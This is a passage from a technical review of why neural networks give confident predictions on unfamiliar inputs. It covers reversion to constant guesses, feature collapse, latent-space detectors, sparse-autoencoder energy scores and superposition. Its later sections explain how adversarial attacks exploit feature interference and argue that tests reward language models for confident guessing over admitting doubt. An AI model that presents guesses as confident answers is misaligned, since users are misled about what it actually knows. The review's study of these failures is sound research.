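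In their explanation, training tunes each layer's weights to respond strongly to a few directions in which the activations of training inputs lie. An unfamiliar input has less of its activation in those directions, so its signal weakens at each layer until the output depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every input. If this shrinks the gap between two classes' logits from 4 to 1, confidence drops from 98% to 73%.

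Kang and colleagues measured these weakening signals on rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. They saw similar trends in networks with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither. When they replaced the activations in a late layer with zeros, the output closely matched the best constant guess. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found that networks with bias terms learn the constant guess early in training, before they learn to use the input, which may explain this default.

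The ReLU theorem and reversion can both hold for the same network. The theory in Kang and colleagues' work covers ReLU networks whose inputs have length at most 1. In such a network without biases, doubling the input doubles every score. An unusual input of normal size can therefore produce a weak signal and low confidence, even though the same input multiplied by a million can produce near-certainty.

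Whether reversion means doubt depends on the training labels. Suppose class $k$ makes up a share $q_k$ of the training examples, and a classifier gives every input the same probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$. Its average cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log p_k$$

This is lowest when $p_k = q_k$ for every class, so the best constant guess is the class frequencies. With ten equally common classes, full reversion gives 10% to each, but if one class makes up 95% of the training examples, full reversion gives that class 95% confidence.

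A network trained on medical scans, 95% of them healthy, may label images from an unfamiliar type of scanner healthy with 95% confidence if it can't interpret them. That confidence would be perfectly calibrated if 95% of the new patients were healthy too. If the new scans came mostly from patients with a rare disease, most of the labels would be confident errors. *Exactness at Inference* makes the related point that a plausible, middling numerical prediction arouses less suspicion than an obviously extreme one.

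With a suitable training loss, reversion can also make a network more cautious. Kang and colleagues trained a network on ten balanced classes of photographs to predict a reward of +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Naming any particular class earns an average of $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$, so the best constant guess favours declining. As they added noise to the photographs, the network declined more often. A standard classifier never declined, because "decline" is never the correct label in its training data.

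### Where reversion fails

Predictions tend to revert to the constant, but there are known exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered digits to cause errors, the activations grew and the predictions moved further from the constant. They suspect that the search for a damaging change finds inputs that align unusually well with the network's weights.

Another exception arose without an attacker, in a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. The network reverted when the researchers blurred the pictures, but not when they added impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over an image. Instead, its age estimates rose as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles, and that the noise resembled that texture.

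The evidence for transformers is also weaker than the list of datasets suggests. Only the test on product reviews used a transformer, a small text classifier called DistilBERT. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar inputs, so this selection would move the predictions towards the constant even if unfamiliarity had no effect.

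Reversion also doesn't fit some of the most striking failures. Under reversion, a Go program trained against itself should predict roughly even odds, the best constant guess, but the program discussed in a later section estimated its chance of winning at about 99% in lost positions.

### When softmax confidence falls, and by how much

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that confidence was usually lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, although their digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. For a classifier of ten kinds of objects and animals, confidence distinguished familiar images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. The classifier's average confidence on the scenes was still 72%, whereas full reversion to an even guess across the ten classes would have lowered it to about 10%.

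A similar pattern appeared in text. A program that had learned to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* averaged 81% confidence on tweets and 93% on blogs, which are closer to newspaper prose. Confidence was lower on the less familiar text, the opposite of what the extrapolation view predicts. But confidence hardly separated blog words from newspaper words, with an AUROC of 61%. The program may have labelled most of the blog words correctly, in which case its high confidence on them was reasonable.

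Pearce and colleagues explain the drop through the geometry of the last layer. Let $z$ be the vector of activations that enters it. Each class has its own direction there, and trained networks spread these directions out almost evenly. If the directions are perfectly even and $z$ is equally far from all but the nearest one, then confidence among $K$ classes is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,\exp\!\left[-\lVert z\rVert\left(c + \frac{1}{K-1}\right)\right]}$$

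where $\lVert z\rVert$ is the length of the vector and $c$ is the cosine of its angle to the nearest class direction. Length reflects how strongly the input shows the features that distinguish the classes, and $c$ reflects how familiar the combination is. When either falls, so does confidence.

A network trained on three kinds of digit gave practically 100% confidence to one digit, which had a length of 9.8 and a cosine of 0.64. It gave 68% to a picture of clothing with a length of 2.4 and a cosine of 0.27, for which the formula predicts 76%.

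The even spread of class directions seems to matter. Pearce and colleagues froze the directions in several arrangements and trained the rest of the network around them. Accuracy stayed above 99% in every arrangement, but the AUROC for telling digits from clothing was 99% with evenly spread directions and between 70% and 74% with three lopsided arrangements. They also gave a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white patterns. The patterns that received the highest confidence were noisy but contained recognisable traces of digits.

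This account also predicts confident errors when an unfamiliar input happens to contain the right features. Such an input gets a long vector in a familiar direction, so the last layer responds to it as it would to a real example. A network trained on clothing classified one handwritten digit with practically 100% confidence when the length and direction of the digit's vector were both within the range of the training examples.

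Pearce and colleagues tried to measure how often each problem occurs. They trained networks on each of five image datasets and tested whether confidence could separate that dataset from the other four. The average AUROC was 88.4%. Replacing softmax with a density model, which estimates how common each kind of activation vector was in training, raised the average to 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point gain mainly to extrapolation, meaning vectors that lay away from the training examples but in an area of high confidence. They attribute the remaining 7.4-point gap to a perfect score to overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar inputs produced similar vectors.

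The split is approximate, because the 4.2 points include the effect of ambiguous training images and any weakness in the density model counts as overlap. It also varies with the data. Extrapolation accounted for most of the loss in networks trained on digits or clothing, but overlap accounted for most of it in networks trained on colour photographs. Still, the split suggests that when a network's confidence doesn't show that a photograph is unfamiliar, extrapolation is often not the main reason.

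Networks first trained on a large collection of photographs did much better, with an average AUROC of 99.5% and almost no overlap. But they were also a different type of network and worked on different tasks, such as satellite images and pictures of pets, so the earlier training may not explain all of the difference.

Results for large language models are mixed. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) tested how well the probability of an answer predicts whether it is right after the type of input changes. In a task about prices, typing errors reduced accuracy from 96% to 80%, while a new currency format reduced it only to 91%. Yet probability predicted correctness better after the typing errors than after the currency change. Neither steadily rising confidence nor steady reversion would predict this. But the tests didn't make the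 input gradually stranger, so they can't show how a transformer's confidence changes with distance from the training data.

### Networks designed to be unsure far away

Hein and colleagues first tried to repair the problem with extra training. They generated noise images, searched near each one for the version that received the highest confidence, and trained the network to give every class equal probability there. In a classifier of ten kinds of object and animal, average confidence on noise fell from 83% to 10%. On pictures of house numbers it fell from 80% to 26%, but on photographs from a related collection with different classes it stayed at 76%. The training also did not guarantee low confidence, and multiplying noise by a median factor of 45 still produced 99.9% confidence.

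Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, changed the output formula instead. Alongside the classifier they trained two density models, each a sum of bell-shaped curves. One estimates the density $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ of inputs that belong to the task, and the other the density $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ of images in general. If $s_k(x)$ is the classifier's usual probability for class $k$ out of $K$, the new probability is

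$$p_k(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,s_k(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)\,/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how common unrelated images are assumed to be, and the experiments used $\lambda = 1$. With that value and ten classes, suppose the classifier's confidence is 99.9% but the general density is 99 times the task density. The new confidence is about 11%. The ranking of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same.

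The guarantee requires every curve in the general model to be wider than every curve in the task model. Wider curves fall off more slowly, so the general density is higher than the task density far from the data. For any small $\varepsilon$, Meinke and Hein give a distance from the training examples beyond which no class gets a probability above $(1+\varepsilon)/K$. They also derive an upper limit on confidence that holds for every input in a ball around a given point. That limit is useful only where the task density is low, so a misleading image close to the training data can still get high confidence.

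Rashid and colleagues add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Its score is a positively weighted sum of the squared final activations, so it grows with the square of distance. An ordinary extra class doesn't solve the problem, because its score grows only in proportion to distance, as the other classes' scores do, and may stay below them. If an ordinary score equals the distance $d$ and the extra one equals $0.01d^2$, the extra class has the higher score beyond distance 100.

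The extra class provably keeps the probability of every original class from approaching 100% as an input grows, whatever the network. In ReLU networks, the extra class also provably ends up with the highest probability in almost every direction. Neither proof gives the distance at which this happens. With layer normalisation, the activations stop growing, so the extra class may never have the highest probability.

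Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous images. They compared it with an ordinary extra class trained on similar material and with a density model fitted to a standard network's activations. For each method, they set a cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar ones were also accepted. The distant noise in the table is random images multiplied by 10,000.

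| Method | Distant noise accepted, 10-class network | Realistic unfamiliar images accepted, 10-class network | Realistic unfamiliar images accepted, 100-class network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 100% | 51% | 77% |
| Density model on its activations | 0% | 38% | 66% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 6% | 28% |
| Extra class with squared activations | 0% | 6% | 26% |

Squaring the activations made the extra class reliable on distant noise but hardly changed its results on realistic images. The large improvement on realistic images probably came from the 300,000 additional training images, as the coverage view would predict. The density model rejected all the distant noise but accepted more than a third of the realistic images, so fixing the high confidence far from the data that the ReLU theorem describes is not enough to make a network detect unfamiliar photographs.

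## The view that internal representations misread unusual inputs

According to the representation view, confident errors originate in a network's hidden layers. A detector that uses the network's activations can flag a strange photograph only if that photograph produces different activations from familiar ones. The density model in Rashid and colleagues' comparison missed many unfamiliar images, probably because the hidden layers represented them much like familiar images.

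Researchers have described two contrasting ways hidden layers could misread an input. A network may discard what is strange about the input and keep only what is familiar, or a damaged input may activate extra features unrelated to its content.

### Feature collapse

Training rewards a classifier only for telling its classes apart, so a property of the input that doesn't help with this can disappear from the later layers without raising the training loss. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that a classifier may learn to discard much of its input this way. Unfamiliar inputs can then have the same features as familiar ones, which is called feature collapse.

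A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers $(x_1, x_2)$. In class A, $x_1$ is near −1, and in class B it is near 1. In both classes $x_2$ varies between −1 and 1 and has no connection with the class. A network can separate the classes with the single hidden feature $h = x_1$, and give class B the probability

$$p_B = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4h}}$$

The point (1, 51) is about 50 units from the nearest training example. Its hidden feature is still 1, so the network gives class B a probability of 98.2%, the same as for an ordinary member of that class. No later layer can correct this, because $h$ does not depend on $x_2$. Confidence here stays at its level for familiar inputs, whereas in the ReLU theorem it rises with distance.

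The example depends on $x_2$ having varied during training. If $x_2$ had been zero in every training example, its weight would have stayed at its random starting value, and the network could have put the point (1, 51) in either class with almost any confidence.

In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) studied feature collapse, in which a network maps an unusual input to the same features as a familiar one. Their system was designed to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. It passes the network's features to a Gaussian process, a statistical model that is confident near its training examples and less so elsewhere. Because the Gaussian process receives only the features, collapse makes it confident about both inputs. They found that the usual training objective for this combination directly encourages collapse,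 so adding a Gaussian process as the output layer is not enough to prevent confident errors.

Test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares two small networks on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents of points. Both classified about 99% of points correctly, but one gave the two classes strongly correlated features, which can make its uncertainty estimates unreliable. The other had an extra layer designed to prevent such correlation.

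One remedy is to require the network to preserve distances, at least roughly. If $h(x)$ is the vector of hidden features for input $x$, a bi-Lipschitz constraint says that for any two inputs

$$a\,\lVert x - x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert \;\le\; b\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

The lower limit prevents collapse. With $a = 0.1$, the point (1, 51) would have to be at least about 5 units from every training example in latent space. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that such constraints reduce collapse. Most of the benefit came from residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Training the network to also reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse.

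In the same work, however, forcing a network trained on ordinary digits to represent colour made it do worse on coloured digits. A classifier that ignores colour can correctly classify a red 7 even though it was never trained on one. Discarding information is therefore part of how networks generalise, and collapse is harmful only when the discarded property matters.

Collapse also varies in degree. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) relates it to neural collapse, the tendency of a trained classifier to give all inputs of one class nearly the same vector. Neural collapse concerns inputs the network was trained to group together, so it doesn't necessarily place unusual inputs in the same cluster. But a network that has removed most of the variation within a class retains little that could distinguish an unusual member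 from the rest.

### Noticing only what is missing

In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer proposed a less extreme account, the familiarity hypothesis. Detectors that rely on a classifier's scores can often pick out new kinds of object. Dietterich and Guyer argued that this works because familiar features are missing, not because the network represents anything new.

Such a detector is likely to miss an unfamiliar object when the photograph also contains a familiar one. If a dog stands next to an unknown machine, the dog's features keep the score high. Ordinary confidence has the same weakness. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) includes the largest softmax probability among its familiarity scores, which rank inputs by how likely they are to belong to a known class.

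The hypothesis fits the short activation vector that Pearce and colleagues measured for a picture of clothing, and the weakening signals that Kang and colleagues found for unfamiliar inputs. It may also explain why confidence can change with blur but not with a strange arrangement of familiar parts. Blur removes familiar features, while a strange arrangement may leave most of them in place.

### Distance in latent space

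If collapse were complete, each unfamiliar input would have the same final hidden layer vector as some familiar input, so nobody could tell the two apart by examining that layer. They would also have the same estimated density, which *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) uses as a test. It reports that the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapped in an ordinary network but not in one with a constraint on its features, which rules out full collapse in the constrained network. The overlap in the ordinary network doesn't prove collapse, because two different vectors can have the same density.

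A simpler method uses the distance to the nearest familiar example. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, applied it as follows:

1. Run a set of familiar images through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
2. Divide each vector by its length, so that only its direction matters.
3. Measure the distance from each vector to its nearest neighbour, and find the distance that 99% of them stay within.
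4. Treat a new image in the same way, and flag it if its nearest familiar neighbour is farther away than that.

Suppose a new image has the activations (3, 4). Dividing them by their length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). If the nearest familiar vector is (0.8, 0.6), the distance between the two is 0.28. With a cut-off of 0.2, the method flags the image.

Rainey and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten kinds of target in simulated radar images with heavy random noise added. The table gives the results for one network.

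| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated radar, with noise as in training | 1.6% | 96% |
| Simulated radar, without noise | 66% | 98% |
| Real radar, similar viewing angle | 30% | 69% |
| Real radar, much higher viewing angle | 88% | 26% |
| Photographs of objects | 100% | no correct class |
| Pure random noise | 100% | no correct class |

In the second row, the training images were noisy, so the clean images were the unusual ones. The method flagged two thirds of the clean images, yet the network classified them slightly better than the noisy ones. An input can therefore be far from the training data in latent space and still be easy to classify. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this kind of detection is not a good proxy for accuracy.

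Although the flag was misleading across datasets, it carried some information about errors among the similar images in the third row. The network was right on 52% of the real images that the method flagged and on 76% of the others. In three other networks, which the researchers examined in the same detail, the gap on these images was between 10 and 16 points.

Other methods also use activations in latent space to detect unreliable predictions. For *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks through Statistical Inference on Latent Space* (2023), Sbailò and Ghiringhelli trained networks on handwritten digits with one digit left out. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the activations of correctly classified training images for each layer and class, then rejected predictions whose activations were improbable. At one setting, the method kept 93% of correct predictions and rejected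 76% of images of the missing digit. A group of ten networks that voted on each image kept 95% of correct predictions but rejected only 52% of images of the missing digit. These figures are averages, and results varied a good deal by digit.

Gorbett and Blanchard, in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, trained a linear classifier to separate images that a network had classified correctly from corrupted images, images of unfamiliar classes, adversarial images and ordinary mistakes. The classifier used the last hidden layer and the softmax probabilities, and its AUROC was between 94% and 97% on three image collections. It learned from examples of each kind of failure, so it might do worse on a new kind. Still, a strict version of collapse can't be right for these networks, because their activations often contained signs of trouble that an ordinary softmax layer isn't trained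 to use.

### Extra features in shuffled images and text

The distance between an activation vector and familiar ones doesn't show what the network has computed. To study that, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from a much larger set. Suresh and colleagues used SAEs with 49,152 possible features on a vision model with 768 activations per image patch. They call these features "concepts", though whether each one represents a concept is disputed.

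*From Noise to Narrative* trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a model's activations for ordinary inputs and then scrambled the inputs. When photographs were cut into square patches and shuffled, the smallest patches, 28 pixels wide, raised the average number of active features by 38 at layer 6, where the increase was largest. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, shuffling single words had its largest effect at layer 9, with 81 extra active features on average. Shuffling larger patches or longer runs of words had less effect.

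These results go against the simplest version of feature collapse, in which a strange input produces only familiar activations. They may still fit the familiarity hypothesis, although shuffled inputs would seem to have fewer recognisable features. Shuffling leaves every word and patch intact, and each can still activate its own features. A network could therefore lose the features of the whole scene but gain others from its scattered parts.

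Suresh and colleagues trained SAEs only on the vision model's responses to 1.3 million images of random pixels. They then looked for the ordinary photographs that most strongly activated the resulting features. For many features, the top 16 photographs had closely related labels, as if the feature stood for one kind of thing.

To check that the model used these features, they added a feature's direction to its activations while it processed unrelated photographs. They counted the feature as steerable only if the model's label switched to the feature's concept for all 32 photographs in a random batch. Some features passed, mostly in the early and middle layers. This is good evidence that the model's responses to noise vary along directions that also have meaning when it processes photographs. It is weaker evidence about how the model interprets any one noise image, because the artificial change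 to the activations may be much larger than any that noise produces.

### Typing errors

Large language models are trained on text with plenty of typing errors, so it is hard to tell what is unusual for them. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, therefore trained a small, 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on simple, presumably typo-free stories written by another language model. Their model processed one character at a time, so a misspelling couldn't change how the text was divided into tokens.

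The researchers then swapped neighbouring letters, replaced letters with nearby ones on the keyboard, or changed capitalisation. The number of different features active somewhere in a passage rose almost linearly with the share of affected words. When every word had an error, this number was nearly 30% higher than for clean text at the seventh of the model's eight layers.

They also added errors to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The table includes results from a second version of the test, designed to exclude questions that models might have seen in training.

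| Model | MMLU, no errors | MMLU, errors in 5% of words | Second version, no errors | Second version, errors in 75% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% | 53.7% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% | 65.3% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% | – | – |

GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, lost nearly 5 points even though most of its written reasoning suggested it had detected the errors. In Llama, the number of active features rose with the errors, by up to about 10% on the second version of the test.

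Llama lost almost 16 points on MMLU when 5% of words had errors, but only about 7 on the second version when 75% did. Memorisation could explain part of this difference, since a small change to a question may stop a model from recalling its answer. GPT-4o mini lost 7 points on MMLU when 5% of words had errors, and only 6 more when 75% did. In the small model, however, the feature count rose steadily with the error rate. If extra features caused the loss of accuracy, the first few would have caused much of it, which would need explaining.

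### The energy score

An SAE's training loss balances accuracy against brevity. If $x$ is a vector of activations, $z$ is the list of feature strengths and $D$ is the matrix that turns those strengths back into activations, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the feature strengths, which are never negative, and multiplies the total by a constant $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and two features with strengths 2 and 1 leave a squared error of 0.5, the loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.8. A third feature with strength 0.5 raises the second term by 0.05, so adding it lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.05.

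After training, Suresh and colleagues combined the reconstruction error and the active features into one number, the energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - Dz\rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median squared error on the SAE's training data, so the first term is 1 for a typical vector. The constant $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which feature $i$ was active. The logarithm is large for rare features, zero for a feature that is active half the time and negative for more common ones.

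Suppose $s$ is 0.5. A clean word has a squared error of 0.5 and activates one feature with strength 2 and $p = 0.1$, and another with strength 1 and $p = 0.2$. Its energy is

$$1 + 2\log 9 + \log 4 \approx 6.8$$

After a typing error, the squared error is 0.8, and a third feature appears with strength 1 and $p = 0.001$. The energy is now

$$1.6 + 2\log 9 + \log 4 + \log 999 \approx 14.3$$

Most of the increase comes from the one rare feature. The formula also weights features by their strength, so the score isn't just a count. If every activation doubled, the energy would usually rise even though the mix of features stayed the same.

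In the small story model, average energy was 528 for clean text and 569 for the same text with errors in half its words. When a fifth of the words had errors, the energy score separated damaged from clean passages with an AUROC of 82%. Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the average activation relative to the usual spread, reached 76%. Entropy, which measures how evenly probabilities are spread, reached 57%, not far above chance. When four fifths of the words had errors, energy reached 99.9%, Mahalanobis distance 98% and entropy 78%.

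The weak result for entropy bears most directly on confidence. It suggests that moderate damage to an input can clearly change a model's activations while hardly changing the spread of its probabilities. The representation view predicts this, though the evidence comes from one small model.

Suresh and colleagues also used the score to choose training examples. They sorted passages containing typing errors into ten equal-sized groups by energy and trained a separate copy of the small model on each group. The training loss ignored the positions of the errors, so the model could learn to read misspelled text without learning to produce it. Allen-Zhu and Li did not exclude errors from the loss, and their models learned to do both.

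Training on passages above the 70th percentile gave a final loss more than 3% lower than training on the lowest group. At the highest error rate, the top group reached the lowest group's final loss with two thirds as many training steps. Choosing passages by Mahalanobis distance gave a smaller benefit, and choosing them by entropy gave almost none. The researchers describe the gains as fairly minimal in Llama, which was probably already trained on many typing errors.

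The fine-tuning result shows that the score identifies passages the model learns more from. This fits the coverage view just as well, because the passages least like the earlier training data helped most. The result does not show that the extra features cause errors.

### What a feature count measures

An SAE learns to describe the activations it was trained on with few features, so it would probably need more for almost any other vector. For example, an SAE trained on vectors that point either east or north could have one feature for each direction and describe each vector with a single feature. A vector of the same length pointing north-east would need both features, even if it didn't contain two concepts. The rise in the number of features may therefore measure how poorly the SAE's features fit the activations rather than how many concepts the model has inferred.

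Suresh and colleagues partly accept this. They treat the SAE as a stand-in for the region where a model's ordinary activations lie, and say that their method doesn't need individual features to be interpretable. They repeated the small-model experiments with SAEs trained from three other random starting points and got nearly identical results, so the findings are unlikely to be an accident of one SAE. But any SAE trained on clean text would probably struggle with unusual activations, so similar results across SAEs don't resolve the objection. If the features don't need to be interpretable, it is also unclear why extra ones should count as spurious concepts.

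*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives another reason not to equate features with concepts. In it, SAEs trained on points arranged in a circle divided the circle into arcs and gave each arc its own feature, so one continuous property became 4, 8 or 24 features depending on the size of the SAE. If typing errors only spread a passage's activations more widely around such a circle, the number of different features would rise without any new concept. This could have affected the small-model experiment, because it counted different features over a whole passage.

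*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves that an SAE will mix separate features together if its fixed limit on active features is too low. Suresh and colleagues avoided SAEs with a fixed limit, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to theirs, but it shows that an SAE's features can be wrong even when training achieves its objective.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that one type of sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructed activations from unfamiliar images well, so SAEs don't always fail outside their training data. Across all layers of one vision model, 479 of its 491,520 SAE features matched a broad category almost perfectly, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions. SAE features are evidently not arbitrary, though few passed this strict test.

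A high energy score also doesn't imply a mistake. Passages from Shakespeare averaged 600 in the small story model, higher than stories with errors in half their words, and modern poetry averaged 558. Shakespeare's vocabulary and grammar differ from those of a simple story, so extra features might represent them correctly. The score can be high for unfamiliar text even when no information has been lost.

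### Whether extra features cause errors

Damage to an input could increase the number of features and lower accuracy without the extra features causing the drop. Removing them would then not help. Suresh and colleagues ran two kinds of intervention that bear on this possibility.

In the 2025 work, Suresh and colleagues had Gemma 2B, a small language model, summarise 1,006 articles, and a separate program scored each summary from 0 for faithful to 1 for largely invented. The features that an article activated at layer 11 predicted about 27% of the variation in these scores on articles held out for testing. When the researchers set the ten features most closely associated with invented content to zero, the average score for the quarter of articles with the worst summaries fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

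This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, because the researchers changed the activations and the output changed. It leaves three questions open:

- The articles were ordinary text, so the test doesn't involve the extra features that shuffling or typing errors produce.
- To remove the ten features, the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them, which also removed anything the SAE couldn't reconstruct.
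- They looked at the worst summaries, and extreme scores tend to be less extreme on a second attempt. This could explain part of the fall if the model doesn't write the same summary each time.

In the 2026 intervention, Suresh and colleagues took passages that speech-recognition software had transcribed with mistakes, paired them with clean versions, and asked Llama questions about them. They trained small additions to the model so that the features activated by faulty transcripts moved closer to the average for clean text. The share of exactly correct answers on the transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%.

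On clean passages, however, the score also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so the gap between clean and faulty text narrowed by only about one point, from 10.5 to 9.6. Most of the benefit seems to have come from something that helps question answering in general, perhaps practice with passages of this type, and not from removing features that the faults had introduced. The researchers used the same technique against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and report that far fewer succeeded afterwards.

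A direct test would identify the features that appear only after damage, remove only those, and check whether accuracy recovers on damaged text but stays the same on clean text. It would also need to remove an equal number of randomly chosen features for comparison.

Even if extra features cause errors, they don't by themselves explain high confidence. Suppose a classifier gives two classes logits of 4 and 0, which makes it 98% confident in the first. An extra feature that adds 3 to the second logit lowers that confidence to 73%, while one that adds 3 to the first raises it to 99.9%. A random mixture of extra features might well push in both directions and lower the model's confidence. The MMLU experiments measured accuracy, not the probability of each answer, so they don't show whether extra features raise or lower confidence.

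Later sections return to internal signals, covering activation differences in KataGo and features in language models that respond to known and unknown names.

### Interference between features

Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, is one proposed explanation for why a feature can become active when nothing in the input corresponds to it. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, an image classifier that computes scores for 1,000 classes from a vector of 512 numbers. At most 512 directions in that space can be at right angles to each other, so some class directions have to overlap.

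If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, a layer that looks for feature $j$ obtains

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The first term is the feature's true strength, and the sum is interference from other features. The interference does little harm when only a few features are active at once. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains that a network can also learn a negative bias that cancels small false readings.

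Suppose each of the other features overlaps with feature $j$ by 0.1, and the network's bias subtracts 0.5 from every reading. Three active features of strength 1 produce interference of 0.3, which the bias removes. Ten produce 1.0, so feature $j$ gets a reading of 0.5 although it is absent from the input. The next layer processes this reading as if the feature were present, and an attacker can exploit further overlaps there.

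This account also explains how a network can tolerate random noise and still be vulnerable to attack. Overlaps can be positive or negative, and if their signs were random in the example, ten features would typically produce interference of about 0.3, again too little to pass the bias. But an attacker can choose features whose overlaps all have the same sign, so the interference adds up. If the resulting false reading favours one class, that class's logit rises just as it would for a real example, so the network would make the error with high confidence.

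Overlap is unavoidable in such a network, but it may not be the main reason that attacks succeed. If it is, otherwise similar networks with fewer features per dimension should be harder to attack. Interference probably doesn't explain the extra features in misspelled or shuffled text. More active features add more terms to the sum, but ordinary damage should not favor overlaps with the same sign, so most of the interference should cancel out.

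## The view that training rewards answering over admitting doubt

An image classifier has to divide all its probability among its classes, but a language model can write "I don't know". The incentive view is a proposed explanation of why it so often writes an answer instead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) set out the main argument for this view in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They claim that learning from text makes some false statements unavoidable, and that the usual tests then favour models that guess. OpenAI's summary for general readers, also titled *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), defines a hallucination as a confidently generated answer that isn't true.

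### Errors that follow from pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues assume that every statement in this text is true, to show that a model can produce falsehoods without having learned any.

Their proof turns the model into a classifier of statements. Suppose there are $V$ valid statements and $E$ plausible false ones. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/E$. Its test consists half of real text and half of false statements drawn at random. If the classifier is wrong on a share $m$ of this test, and a share $h$ of what the model writes is false, then

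$$h \;\ge\; 2m - \frac{V}{E} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of real text.

Each false statement makes up $1/(2E)$ of the test. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model must give that statement a probability above $1/E$, so the statement adds at least twice as much to $h$ as to $m$. The classifier's other mistakes are true statements that it rejects because the model gives them a probability of at most $1/E$. If $\delta$ is zero, the statements at or below this threshold have the same total probability under the model as in real text. True statements can account for at most $V/E$ of the model's total, because each has a probability of at most $1/E$, so false statements must make up the rest.

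A question about a person's birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. If the classifier is wrong 40% of the time and $\delta$ is zero, at least 79% of the model's replies are false.

A second theorem predicts how common such errors are for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. It uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. A calibrated model assigns about that much probability to birthdays it hasn't seen, and nearly all of it goes to wrong dates. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound subtracts small terms that lower this to about 18% for 100 million training facts. The later, peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language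 models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely agree with this relationship.

These theorems predict that a model will make errors, but not that it will be confident in them. A calibrated model that has never seen someone's birthday should give each date a probability of about 0.3%. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. The variation suggests that the model spread its probability over many dates, even though each reply gave a date with no sign of doubt.

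The theorems also assume that the questions resemble the training data. Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar questions as a separate cause of error, and give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Still, rare facts and unusual inputs may have something in common, because *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models treat concepts that don't exist much as they treat rare ones.

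### Why a guess scores better than a blank

After pretraining, developers train a model further on good answers, human preferences or automatic grades. This could in principle teach it to decline to answer when unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of doubt. Even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday then has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

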